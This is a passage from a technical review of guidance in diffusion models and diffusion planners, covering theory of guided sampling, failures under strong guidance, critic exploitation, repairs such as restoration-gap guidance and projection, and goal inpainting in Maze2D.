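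Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, give an example in which guided sampling misses the tilted distribution even with perfect scores. They place two classes on separate intervals of a line, so P is 1 for every clean sample of the desired class and 0 for the rest. Raising these values to a positive power doesn't change them, so the tilted distribution is the same at every positive scale. They use a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise. They prove that as w grows, nearly all samples land near the end of the desired interval farthest from the other class, even though every point in that interval satisfies the condition equally well.

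They also study two overlapping classes, N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1). For large enough w, nearly all guided samples for the first class lie above √w, but the peak of the tilted distribution moves only about half as fast as log w. At w = 100, the peak is near 2.5, while √w is 10.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that the resulting distribution also depends on the sampler. At the same guidance scale, guided DDPM, which adds noise at every step, and guided DDIM, which is deterministic, produce different distributions, and neither produces the tilted one. In the limit of infinitely small steps, guided DDPM alternates between a predictor, which takes a DDIM step towards the ordinary conditional distribution, and a corrector, which applies Langevin dynamics aimed at a sharpened version of the current noisy distribution. Langevin dynamics takes small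 uphill steps in log-probability and adds noise. The corrector has only a limited time to act at each noise level, so guidance can be seen as repeated partial sharpening.

The same problem arises without Gaussian noise in masked diffusion models, which are common for text and work by hiding symbols called tokens and then restoring them. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solve the guided process exactly, assuming a perfect model and no numerical error. They find that guidance samples the tilted distribution when there is one token but not when there are two. With two, the sampler restores one token while the other is still hidden, so it tilts probabilities that are averaged over the hidden token. They also find that the process changes abruptly when w is large. In simulations with one token, their sampler matched the theory at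 small w but stopped improving at large w, which they attribute to these abrupt changes.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive a full formula for the guided distribution in a model that they consider more realistic. The unconditional model is a single Gaussian, a crude fit, while the conditional model is a mixture of Gaussians whose centres are equally far from its mean. With a deterministic sampler and ω = 1 + w, guidance has two effects:

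- Each centre moves ω times as far from the unconditional mean, and each component's variance grows by the factor ω.
- A weighting then favours samples near one particular point, the output that the sampler produces when its starting noise is exactly zero.

Suppose the conditional components are N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), the unconditional distribution is N(0, 1) and ω = 3. The tilted distribution peaks at about −9 and 9, whereas the guided formula gives peaks near −8.3 and 8.3, with each component skewed towards zero. This collapse towards the centre is limited because the spread of the weighting never falls below one standard deviation of an original component, however large ω becomes.

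Tests on image generators support both effects. Pfrommer and colleagues used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated images from 512 starting noises at each scale, plus a reference image from noise without its coarse structure, as a stand-in for zero noise. As the scale rose, a larger share of the images matched the reference's version, although some of the other version remained even at high scales. If both versions fit the prompt equally well, tilting would leave the split unchanged. A planner with two equally good routes round an obstacle could lose variety in the same way, but Pfrommer and colleagues tested only images.

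### When the models are imperfect

Large scales also magnify errors in the learned networks. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any nonzero level of score error, there are distributions and errors of that size for which a large enough w sends nearly all samples outside the data. In their analysis, strong guidance first pushes a sample past the edge of the data, and the score must then bring it back. The network has seen few examples out there, so its error can be large there even when its average error is small. They suggest choosing the largest w at which samples do not leave the data and return in this way. The theorem shows that such failures can happen but does not estimate how often they do.

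The classifier can also introduce errors. An exact gradient weakens once success is likely, so a classifier that becomes certain too early stops steering too early. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found this in image classifiers, which stayed almost completely certain about their most confident quarter of samples through most of the denoising. Fine-tuning the classifier to make its confidence match its accuracy improved the Fréchet inception distance by about 3%. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that larger guidance scales push samples further from the classifier's decision boundary, and that different classifiers can lead to entirely different denoising paths. The same scale can therefore have different effects with different classifiers.

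### Direction without calibration

The most general positive result is in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025), which proves that guidance with w > 0 lowers the average of 1/P compared with plain conditional sampling, for essentially any data distribution. This average depends mostly on the samples with the lowest P, since one with P = 0.01 counts fifty times as much as one with P = 0.5. In simulations with mixtures of Gaussians and with 20,000 ImageNet images, the average kept falling as the scale rose, but at every scale below 10 some samples had a lower P than their unguided counterparts.

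The theorem carries over to plans if the condition is that every step is optimal, so that P = exp(J). Raising the scale above 1 then lowers the average of exp(−J), in which a plan with return −5 counts 55 times as much as one with return −1, so very bad plans become rarer overall. This does not guarantee a higher average return. It also assumes that guidance is exact at a scale of 1, which is not true of Diffuser's squared-error predictor. For Diffuser, only experiments support the claim that a higher scale gives better plans.

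Even when guidance is inexact, the sum of the squared guidance corrections gives an upper limit on the KL divergence between the finished plans and the prior, provided the sampler adds fresh noise. But inexact guidance does not guarantee the highest possible average return for that divergence. In the example with a goal at 4, squared-error guidance at β = 3 ends 7.7 nats from the prior, whereas exact tilting would end 4.8 nats away. A tilted distribution with the same average return as the guided samples would be 7.4 nats from the prior. In this simple case, nearly all of the error is in calibration, and tuning the scale against measured return could recover most of what exact guidance offers.

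## What goes wrong when guidance is strong?

Strong guidance produces two kinds of bad plan. An infeasible plan, such as a path through a wall, is off the data manifold, the thin region of trajectory space that contains realistic trajectories, so the real system cannot execute it. The system can execute an overrated plan, but the plan earns a lower return than the critic (the learned network that estimates returns) predicted. Guidance pushes plans toward higher predicted returns, even where the critic overestimates them, so both problems tend to grow with the guidance scale. In most experiments that cover a wide enough range of scales, performance rises to a peak and then falls as the scale increases.

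### A small error that guidance magnifies

In the earlier example, a legged robot could walk, jog or sprint, with prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and estimated returns of 1, 2 and 3. Now suppose the estimates for walking and jogging are correct, but the robot's legs cannot follow the sprint that the diffusion model occasionally generates, so its true return is 0.

| β | Probability of sprint | Estimated return | True return |
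|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.83 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.46 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 2.94 | 0.12 |

A little guidance helps because it moves more probability to jogging than to sprinting. The true return peaks at about 1.14 near β = 1.2 and then falls sharply, while the estimated return keeps rising. A user who saw only the estimates would conclude that more guidance was always better.

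The numbers would be the same if the robot could sprint but the critic had badly overrated sprinting. The two problems need different remedies, though, since testing whether the robot can follow a plan would catch an infeasible sprint but not a feasible one that the critic overrated.

An imperfect feasibility test delays the collapse in true return but doesn't prevent it. If the test removes nine out of ten infeasible sprints, the true return peaks higher, at about 1.46, and at a larger β of about 2.8. By β = 5 it has fallen to 0.76, whereas a perfect test would give 1.94.

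### How plans leave the data

At each denoising step, the score pulls the sample towards the data and guidance may push it away. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, work out when the push wins. Their analysis concerns safety guidance, which steers plans away from obstacles, but the same reasoning applies to any added gradient. They prove that the expected squared distance from the data manifold grows during a small step if

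d · (f − C) > R/2

Here d is the sample's current distance from the manifold, f is the part of the guidance that points directly away from it, and C is an upper limit on the size of the score. R bounds a term that comes from the random noise and the shape of the manifold. Yang and colleagues call this failure manifold rupture. Guidance that points along the manifold does not count towards f, so a large guidance scale is harmless if the guidance moves a plan from one realistic trajectory to another. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker guidance can also push plans off the manifold.

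Plans can be infeasible even without a return gradient. Lee and Choi gave planners only a start and a goal in Maze2D, drew increasing numbers of plans for each pair, and counted the pairs for which at least one plan crossed a wall. Diffuser produced plans that crossed walls, especially in the largest maze. The count necessarily rises with the number of samples. If 1% of plans cross a wall, a set of 100 contains at least one such plan 63% of the time, and a critic that gives short cuts high scores may select it.

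A good-looking plan can also fail because its actions do not produce its states. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) compared three ways of guiding a diffusion model to follow a reference path. It measured the cost of the planned path and of the path that resulted from executing the planned controls without replanning. On one randomly generated reference, the executed costs were 3.88, 1.29 and 0.18. The best method preserved the learned relationship between states and controls, and its plans kept most of their improvement when executed.

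### What happens as the scale rises

Few experiments vary only the guidance scale and report both feasibility and success. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the most informative one. Its planner generates subgoals, which are intermediate states for a separate low-level controller to reach, instead of whole trajectories. Classifier-free guidance steers the subgoals towards the final goal, and a scale of 1 means plain conditional sampling. The experiment kept the trained networks fixed and tried four scales on two tasks: AntMaze-Giant, a version of AntMaze with a very large maze, and Scene-Play, in which a robot arm manipulates several objects in sequence.

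| Task | Scale | Task success | Valid and reached | Valid subgoals | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Giant | 1 | 46.0% | 68.8% | 100.0% | 1.6 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 3 | 69.2% | 62.1% | 100.0% | 1.7 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 5 | 56.4% | 51.6% | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 10 | 27.0% | 40.6% | 96.9% | 2.1 |
| Scene-Play | 1 | 35.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| Scene-Play | 3 | 50.4% | 90.7% | 96.5% | 2.0 |
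| Scene-Play | 5 | 62.6% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 2.4 |
| Scene-Play | 10 | 35.2% | 45.3% | 84.4% | 3.7 |

Every increase in guidance scale made the subgoals harder to reach, even when it improved success. Moderate guidance presumably improved success because subgoals that pointed more directly at the goal made up for the ones the robot missed. At a scale of 10, success fell below its unguided level in the maze and back to that level in Scene-Play. Checking only whether each subgoal is a valid state would miss most of these failures. In the maze at a scale of 10, 96.9% of subgoals were valid, but the robot reached only 40.6% of them.

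Other sweeps report only scores, so we can't tell from them whether the plans were infeasible or overrated. In *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, the normalized scores at scales of 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.25 and 2.5 were 72, 80.3, 81.5, 76.5 and 72. The paper calls its planner robust to the choice of scale, but changing the scale from 2 to either 1.5 or 2.5 lowered the score by 9.5 points.

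*Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) tested five scales for value guidance on 100 random starts and targets. Success was 51% at a scale of 0.0001, 58% at 0.0005, 65% at 0.001, 47% at 0.01 and 54% at 0.1. With 100 trials per setting, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the evidence for a peak is weak.

*MetaDiffuser* (2023) found no clear trend on six tasks as the classifier-free scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0. This is the strongest evidence against a narrow optimum, but the range is short. The subgoal planner performed best at a scale of 3 in one task and 5 in the other, so a sweep that stopped at 2 would have missed the decline at higher scales.

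Two methods that guide single actions instead of plans also perform worse when guidance is too strong. In *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scales of 10 or 15 generally worked best, scales below 5 were too weak, and performance dropped above 20, which the paper attributes to samples outside the data distribution. In *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a scale of 0.1 beat no guidance, but performance fell quickly at larger scales. When the sampler also rescaled the guidance, performance held up over a much wider range. The best scales in these experiments range from 0.001 to 15, partly because the papers use different conventions and reward units.

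### When the return estimate is wrong

The cleanest evidence about overrated plans comes from a planner that involves no diffusion model. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies MPPI, a method that samples many action sequences and averages them with weights that grow exponentially with predicted return, much as tilting does. The rewards came from a model trained on human preferences. For each task, the paper plots the change in true return against the distance d that the weighting moved the planner from a plain average of its samples. The points fall close to a curve of the form

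change in true return = a·d − b·d²

For the simulated walkers, true return rose until d was about 1.0 to 1.2 and then fell. On this curve, the whole gain disappears at twice the best distance. In two robot-arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, any optimization pressure from the learned reward lowered true return. In a third, opening a window, true return improved throughout. The paper also reports results for a perfect scorer at the same distances, which separates errors in the reward from losses caused by moving away from the average. On the drawer, the plate and a running task, hard search with the learned reward fell 590 to 720 points short of the perfect scorer.

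More preference data helped on the drawer task, where a small amount of optimization began to improve performance at about 1,200 labels. On the plate task, the same approach did not improve performance even with 2,000 labels.

A return signal can also become uninformative. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied automatic bidding, in which a planner spends an advertiser's budget across a long series of auctions. They trained a return-guided diffusion planner only on recordings between the 10th and 30th percentiles of return, then repeatedly retrained it on its own trajectories. On the main benchmark, its score rose from 65.3 to 74.9 after one round, then stalled at 77.5 and 77.8. The same kind of planner trained on the full dataset scored 102.0. In a version with sparser rewards, the score rose from 15.7 to 16.9, then fell to 16.0.

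Yao and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the direction of the return guidance and the direction of improvement according to the planner trained on all the data. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Late in denoising, it fell to 0.11 for plans with returns above the training range.

Their geometric analysis shows why a larger scale cannot fix this. Assume that return depends only on the distance d between the current plan and a single best plan. A guidance step of length v, at an angle θ to the right direction, changes the expected squared distance by

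−2dv·cos θ + v² + Dσ²

where D is the number of entries in the plan and σ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise in each entry. The best step length is v = d·cos θ, which removes d²cos²θ before the noise term. With a cosine of 0.11, that is only 1.2% of the squared distance, and a step more than twice as long moves the plan further from the best one. With D = 768, σ = 0.01 and d = 1, noise adds 0.077, about six times what the best step removes. The single best plan and the round landscape are simplifications, but the calculation shows how guidance can run out of useful direction before it runs out of strength.

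### Testing a plan by damaging it

One repair detects infeasible plans by adding noise to them and checking whether the model restores them. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, define the restoration gap of a plan τ as

gap(τ) = E‖τ − restore(τ + noise)‖

The test adds a large amount of Gaussian noise to a plan, denoises it, and measures the gap, which is the Euclidean distance between the result and the original. Averaging the gap over several draws of noise estimates its expected value. The denoiser usually restores a feasible plan to something close to the original, but tends to replace a wall-crossing plan with a more realistic one. In Maze2D-Large, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps than normal plans, and the gap predicted poor performance better than two quality scores from image generation did.

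Lee and colleagues also prove that a threshold on the gap can make both kinds of classification error rare. The proof assumes that the score is larger, by a sufficient margin, on every infeasible plan than on any feasible one, which is much of what the test is supposed to establish. A feasible plan that is rare in the recordings may also restore badly.

To provide guidance from the gap, a second network G learns to predict it from partly denoised plans. The combined guidance is α(∇J − k∇G), which raises the predicted return and lowers the predicted gap. This improved Diffuser's score from 123.5 to 135.4 on Maze2D-Large but made little difference in the two smaller mazes. On block stacking with a robot arm, the score rose from 53.3 to 63.3 when no order was required and from 44.3 to 53.0 when the order was specified.

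On locomotion, Lee and colleagues report an average gain from 75.3 to 81.2. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, because Diffuser's original average was 77.5. Nearly half of the reported gain comes from the Hopper medium dataset, where Lee and colleagues list Diffuser at 58.5 and Lee and Choi list it at 74.3.

The gap predictor is a learned network that guidance can exploit. When Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget, plans became adversarial to the predictor and performance fell. They reasoned that a sequence of transitions, rather than one isolated entry, should make a plan infeasible, so they added a penalty on abrupt jumps in how much each part of the plan contributes to the predicted gap. The penalty raised the Maze2D-Large score further, to 143.9, and prevented much of the decline at large budgets.

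### Pulling a plan back towards the recordings

Lee and Choi's method, LoMAP, corrects the plan during sampling and needs no additional training. It counters the drift that they attribute to inexact guidance. After each guided denoising step, it does the following:

1. Estimate the clean plan behind the current noisy one.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. Add noise to these neighbours until they match the current noise level.
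4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions that explain 99% of the variation among them.
5. Replace the current plan with its projection onto the subspace that these directions span.

The projection removes any part of the plan that the neighbours do not share. In the wall-crossing test, it produced fewer infeasible start-goal pairs than Diffuser or restoration gap guidance. It raised Diffuser's score on Maze2D-Large from 123.0 to 151.9 and the average on locomotion from 77.5 to 82.8.

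Projection helped most in AntMaze, where generating a whole route at once works poorly. It raised Diffuser's average score there from 13.3 to 34.2. It also raised the score of a hierarchical planner, in which one diffusion model proposes subgoals and another fills in the motion between them, from 55.3 to 86.7. Many of the planner's original subgoals led through walls, so the low-level model had no feasible route to follow.

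Projection does not guarantee a feasible plan. A flat subspace that contains two trajectories also contains mixtures of them, so a plan that goes through an obstacle can remain after projection if some neighbours pass the obstacle on one side and some on the other. The planner also has to store the dataset and search it at every denoising step.

### Checking the transitions

Other repairs test whether each state in a plan follows from the previous state and action. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to finished plans. It builds on DV, a planner that samples many plans without guidance and executes the one its critic scores highest. In a Maze2D test with 500 candidates per decision, the highest-scoring plan sometimes crossed walls or left the maze. Selecting plans by score can therefore exploit the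 critic's errors even without gradient guidance.

The SAGE method learns a compact representation of states from the recordings, then trains a predictor to estimate the next state's representation from the current one and the action. A plan's energy is the average prediction error over its first ten steps. Later steps matter less because the controller replans before it reaches them. SAGE discards the 20% of candidate plans with the highest energy and chooses among the rest by the critic's score minus 0.1 times the energy.

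To check the energy, Lu, Han and colleagues shuffled the actions within short stretches of recorded trajectories. The energy rose sharply at those points and separated them from normal steps with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. SAGE raised DV's average from 82.9 to 84.4 on locomotion, from 81.6 to 84.5 on AntMaze and from 81.8 to 85.6 on kitchen tasks. The gain on Maze2D, from 161.6 to 163.1, was too small to distinguish from chance. These are modest improvements on a strong planner, and they require 6.8% more computing time.

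Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, put the transition test into the guidance itself. They train a model T that gives the probability of the next state, and steer the plan with

∇(sum of predicted rewards) + λ · ∇(sum of log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ))

The second term favours plans whose steps are likely under the learned dynamics. The method also changes the diffusion model's training in similar ways. The full system averaged 87.9 on locomotion, against 77.5 for Diffuser. Removing only the transition guidance lowered scores on six Hopper and Walker datasets by 1.1 to 4.4 points. The full system leads Diffuser by about 12 points on average on those datasets, so most of its advantage comes from the training changes.

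Yang and colleagues use no safety guidance. They group recorded states into the nodes of a graph and connect two nodes if a recording goes from one to the other within a fixed time. The planner deletes unsafe nodes, finds the shortest remaining path and uses a diffusion model only for the short stretches between nodes. In 100 maze episodes with random starts and goals, 98% reached the goal without a collision, compared with 40–50% for earlier planners.

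### Does planning inside the model prevent exploitation?

Janner and colleagues introduced planning by sampling because optimizers find adversarial examples in learned dynamics models. The evidence suggests that the trajectory prior limits exploitation when guidance is moderate, but that strong guidance, or selection from many samples, can still exploit the return predictor. Lee and colleagues added a gap predictor as a safeguard, but it was exploited too.

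It is unclear whether success declines less under strong guidance than in conventional search. When Tian and colleagues extended their search in a learned model to 60 rounds, success in the wall task fell from a peak of 56% to 28%, but on two other tasks it fell by only 3 or 4 points. Raising the guidance scale from its best value to 10 reduced the subgoal planner's success from 69.2% to 27.0% in one case and from 62.6% to 35.2% in another. These figures can't be used to rank the two approaches because the tasks and the amounts of optimization differ. A fair test would apply equal optimization pressure to a diffusion planner and a conventional optimizer trained on the same data.

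Tian and colleagues' experiments also show that a plan can fail even when each part of it stays within the recorded range. On a cube-moving task, only 3% of the actions in the searched plans lay outside the range of the training data. Clipping those actions left the failure unchanged, and the final plan still failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. Diffuser's local denoising could allow the same kind of error, because it mainly makes neighbouring steps fit together.

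### What the repairs cost

Most repairs work by keeping plans close to the recordings, so they can also suppress good plans that the recordings lack. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) finds that pretrained diffusion planners tend to produce familiar trajectories rather than new combinations of behaviour, and that gradient guidance often leads to a local optimum among the familiar ones. Restoration gap guidance strengthens this tendency. In Lee and Choi's maze samples, it removed many wall-crossing plans but also clustered the remaining ones around fewer routes. Their projection kept more variety. Adding guidance towards rare plans uncovered more routes but also produced infeasible ones, many of which the projection corrected.

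SAGE has a similar trade-off. Discarding too many candidates removed high-value plans, and weighting the energy too heavily favoured plans that were easy to predict over plans with high returns. Yang and colleagues' graph cannot use a connection that no recording contains, even if the robot could easily make it.

Yao and colleagues added guidance away from the recordings to their stalled bidding planner. They measure unfamiliarity by the error of a denoiser that tries to reconstruct a noisy plan, and they steer towards high values of it. This error is nearly the same quantity as the restoration gap, which Lee and colleagues steer to keep low. With the added guidance, the bidding planner scored 103.4 after one round and 108.4 after three, above the 102.0 of the planner trained on all the data. Raising the scale of this guidance from 1 to 3 to 5 raised the first-round score from 90.2 to 103.4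 to 105.5.

Both approaches can work because an unfamiliar plan in a maze often goes through a wall, while an unfamiliar sequence of bids is usually one that the system can still place. Yao and colleagues had to restrict the measure to quantities that the bidder controls, such as past bids and remaining budget. When they included market conditions such as traffic, the share of generated plans that were both unusual and high in return fell from 30.4% to 19.1%.

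## How does fixing the start and the goal produce a plan?

With inpainting, the user sets the start and the goal of the plan, and the diffusion model fills in everything between them. When the task is to reach a known place, this removes the need for a return predictor, and so avoids the prediction errors that strong guidance exploits.

In the reweighted prior p(τ) · h(τ), the factor h is now a spike at the required values, so the product is the prior restricted to plans that begin at the required start and end at the goal. To sample from it, Janner and colleagues run the unguided denoiser and write the required values back into the array after every denoising step. Diffuser's reward-guided loop already does this for the current state, and goal planning does it for the goal as well.

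### One maze plan

In Maze2D, a state is four numbers (the ball's position and velocity in two directions) and an action is two (the forces on the ball). For the largest maze, Janner and colleagues plan 384 steps ahead, so a plan has 2,304 entries. Fixing the start and goal states sets eight of these entries.

Sampling begins with noise everywhere except in the first and last columns, which are fixed to the start and goal. The denoiser first adjusts the columns near these two to fit them. Over further steps, their influence spreads inwards, helped by the U-Net's compressed layers, which cover longer stretches of the plan. A rough route appears, and if several corridors lead to the goal, the random noise determines which one it takes. The last steps smooth the route and make the velocities consistent with the positions.

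This procedure doesn't measure how good a plan is, so it needs no reward function, critic or guidance scale. A user can set a different goal by changing only the last column.

### The maze experiments

The Maze2D recordings show a controller moving the ball between randomly chosen places, so they don't favor the test goal. At test time, the ball earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Diffuser made one plan at the start of the episode and never revised it. In a second setting, Multi2D, Janner and colleagues drew a new goal for every episode and used the same trained diffusion model.

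| Setting | MPPI | CQL | IQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-Maze | 33.2 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 113.9 |
| Maze2D, Medium | 10.2 | 5.0 | 34.9 | 121.5 |
| Maze2D, Large | 5.1 | 12.5 | 58.6 | 123.0 |
| Maze2D, average | 16.2 | 7.7 | 47.0 | 119.5 |
| Multi2D, average | 21.5 | – | 16.9 | 129.4 |

MPPI used the true dynamics, so model errors cannot explain its low scores. In a large maze, few of the action sequences it samples reach the goal, and the rest earn zero reward, so they don't help the search find better ones.

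IQL was the strongest of the offline algorithms, but it lost most of its score when the goal varied. For the tests with varying goals, Janner and colleagues gave IQL the goal as an input, trained it on goals drawn from later states of the same recordings, and tuned two of its hyperparameters. Diffuser needed no change because its model did not depend on a particular goal.

### From planned states to forces

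The comparison also depends on a component that Janner and colleagues do not describe. Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, report that Diffuser's maze implementation ignores the actions in the plan. A hand-designed controller follows the planned states instead. In the version that Kim, Hong and Kang (2026), in *Diffusion ReRoll*, use, the force is

a = 12.5 · (planned position − position) + 1.2 · (planned velocity − velocity),

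clipped to the allowed range. If the ball is 0.05 behind the plan and 0.1 too slow, the force is 0.745. Controllers of this kind are called PD controllers.

Diffuser's score dropped sharply when Chen and colleagues executed the actions it generated, because the ball drifted away from the states that the plan had paired with those actions. Their model, Diffusion Forcing, executed its own actions and still outscored Diffuser with the controller in all six maze settings.

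The maze scores are therefore evidence that inpainting produces good routes, but not that it produces good actions. The method is open-loop only in the sense that the route stays fixed, since the controller corrects the ball at every step. IQL had to learn the forces itself, so some of Diffuser's lead may come from the controller.

A maze also suits this split between planner and controller unusually well. According to the Farama Foundation's *PointMaze D4RL dataset*, a PD controller following waypoints also generated the D4RL recordings, so the model learned from paths that such a controller can follow. In work on larger mazes, including *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025), a hand-designed controller still moves the ball, but the ant robot needs a learned one.

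Inpainting makes it easy to overestimate a plan in another way. The last column is always the goal, however bad the rest of the plan is, so a controller with time to spare could reach the goal by steering straight for that column. Diffuser's plans cover 128, 265 and 384 steps, while the episodes that Lu, Han and colleagues list for the same mazes last 300, 600 and 800. To keep the controller from succeeding this way in their own tests, Kim and colleagues limited the execution time and had the controller aim for the next-to-last waypoint once the plan ran out.

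### Why overwriting is only approximate

To sample correctly, the denoiser should adjust the free entries based on the true values of the fixed ones. A model trained on arrays with the same noise level in every entry cannot do this directly. The usual fix is to replace the fixed entries with copies of their true values, noised to the current level. The denoiser then adjusts the free entries based on these copies, and the free entries take a rough shape while the copies are still too noisy to give much information about the true values.

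A plan with only two numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose each number has a standard Gaussian prior and their correlation is 0.8. If the fixed number is 2, the free one should average 1.6. With a perfect denoiser and very small steps, overwriting the fixed number with noisy copies of its value gives the free one an average of 1.0. Overwriting it with the clean value at every noise level, as Diffuser does, gives about 1.2 with the same denoiser.

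With noisy copies, the fixed number's pull is about half as strong as it should be when the correlation is weak, and it approaches the right strength only as the correlation approaches 1. In a maze, the start almost determines the state just after it, so overwriting should handle that state well. States halfway along the route are much more weakly correlated with either end.

Trippe, Yim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem* that no improvement in the model removes this error. They found that it hurt their results when they tried to generate a protein around a fixed fragment.

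Training the network on arrays that already contain the clean start and goal yields the exact score for the restricted prior, because the denoising loss then trains the network to make its best guess given the true endpoints. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* describes diffusion planners as trained with fixed start and end states, and Kim and colleagues trained their Diffuser baseline for goal inpainting this way. In such a model, the goal is more like a condition learned in training than a constraint added during sampling.

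### Better-founded ways to fill in a plan

Three remedies work without training for one particular pair of fixed columns.

*RePaint* (2022) starts from the observation that plain overwriting produces image regions of the right kind that do not fit their surroundings. Its remedy is to repeat each denoising step several times. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which fills in dead regions of a particle detector, writes the cycle out:

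1. Add noise to the known values to match the next, slightly lower noise level.
2. Denoise the unknown entries by one step.
3. Join the two parts into one array.
4. Add one step of noise to the whole array and return to step 1.

The added noise doesn't erase everything, so each pass starts from free entries that already reflect the known ones. In the example with two numbers, enough cycles at the last noise levels would bring the average to 1.6. *MGE-LDM* (2025) notes that a single cycle is the same as plain overwriting and that each extra cycle adds computing time. Ten cycles take about ten times as long, which is a serious drawback for a planner that is already slow.

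Trippe and colleagues' method, SMCDiff, denoises K candidates in parallel. It first noises the fixed values to every level and stores the results. At each level it writes the stored values into all K candidates, then weights each candidate by the probability the model assigns to the next, slightly cleaner stored values given that candidate. It draws K new candidates in proportion to these weights and denoises them by one step. This resampling removes candidates early if their free part is becoming incompatible with the fixed part. Trippe and colleagues prove that with a perfect model the samples become exact as K grows. *On diffusion posterior sampling via sequential Monte Carlo for zero-shot scaffolding* (2024) names two later methods of this family, FPS-SMC and MCGDiff.

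Diffusion Forcing changes the training instead. Chen and colleagues give every time step its own random noise level, so the network learns to handle any mixture of clean and noisy steps. They can then fix a step by labelling it as noise-free, which the network has seen in training. Their model runs forwards in time, so it can fix only past steps this way. Kim and colleagues use a network that also takes later steps into account, and they train it on some examples whose final step is nearly clean, so it can plan towards a fixed goal. Their method also repeatedly returns stretches of the plan to full noise and denoises them again, so an early stretch can still change after later ones have taken shape.

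### A constraint compared with a reward

A user could also reward plans for ending near the goal. Fixing the goal is the limit of this approach as β grows. In the earlier example of a single number with a goal at 4, the tilted distribution concentrates at exactly 4 in this limit.

Kim and colleagues tried both on six mazes for a ball or an ant robot. The table gives the average success rates.

| Planner | Goal as a reward | Goal fixed in the plan |
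|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 38.4% | 73.8% |
| Diffusion Forcing | 72.8% | 85.2% |
| Diffusion ReRoll | 88.1% | 90.8% |

Their reward penalizes the squared distance between the goal and every position in the plan. Its gradient pulls each position straight towards the goal, even through walls, whereas fixing the goal sets only the final position. That probably explains part of Diffuser's gap.

The protocols also differ in replanning. With the reward, the planners replanned every 50 steps, which should have helped them, but with the fixed goal they made one plan per episode. Each method also had a separately trained model for each protocol. Kim and colleagues list a single guidance scale per model, 0.1 for Diffuser and 2.0 for the other two, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

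Fixing the goal removes the guidance scale, but the sampled plans still depart from the prior. If a fraction P of the prior's plans end close to the goal, the departure is ln(1/P) nats. That is 2.3 nats if one plan in ten reaches the goal and 13.8 nats if one in a million does. The latter is more than exact tilting gives at β = 5 in any of the earlier examples. The user can reduce this departure only by choosing another goal.

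### Rare and unreachable goals

A rare goal can therefore produce the same unrealistic plans as strong guidance. Lee and Choi's wall-crossing plans came from fixing only a start and a goal. *AdaptDiffuser* (2023), which proposes a rival planner, used the start and goal with the longest path between them in the large Maze2D maze. Diffuser failed to plan a feasible route there, but the rival found one. This single chosen example shows that such failures occur, but not how often.

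If the goal is unreachable, p(τ) · h(τ) is zero for every plan, so there is no distribution to sample from. The sampler still returns an array with the goal in its last column, but the plan must jump or pass through a wall somewhere along the way, and the output doesn't show where. A user needs a separate check to detect this, such as the restoration gap or a test of each transition.

The average weights in SMCDiff estimate how probable the fixed values are under the model, so they can partly warn of an unreachable goal. A very low estimate would suggest that the goal is either out of reach or merely absent from the recordings, but the weights alone aren't enough to determine which.

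### Choosing when to arrive

Writing the goal into the last column fixes when the ball arrives as well as where. If the quickest route takes 300 steps and the plan has 128, the ball would have to move more than twice as fast as it can, so the plan is infeasible even though the goal is reachable. If the plan has too many steps, the model may fill the spare time with a detour, because the ball in the recordings keeps travelling between random places. The detour delays the reward. Janner and colleagues avoided both problems by setting the horizon, the number of steps in the plan, separately for each maze.

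The problem returns if the controller replans on the way, because a new plan of the original length would again take 384 steps, even close to the goal. Diffuser's network accepts shorter arrays, but the user must then estimate the remaining time. The planner could instead keep the full array and fix the part already travelled. Chen and colleagues object that this still requires denoising the whole array when only one step remains, and that it brings back the approximation error of overwriting.

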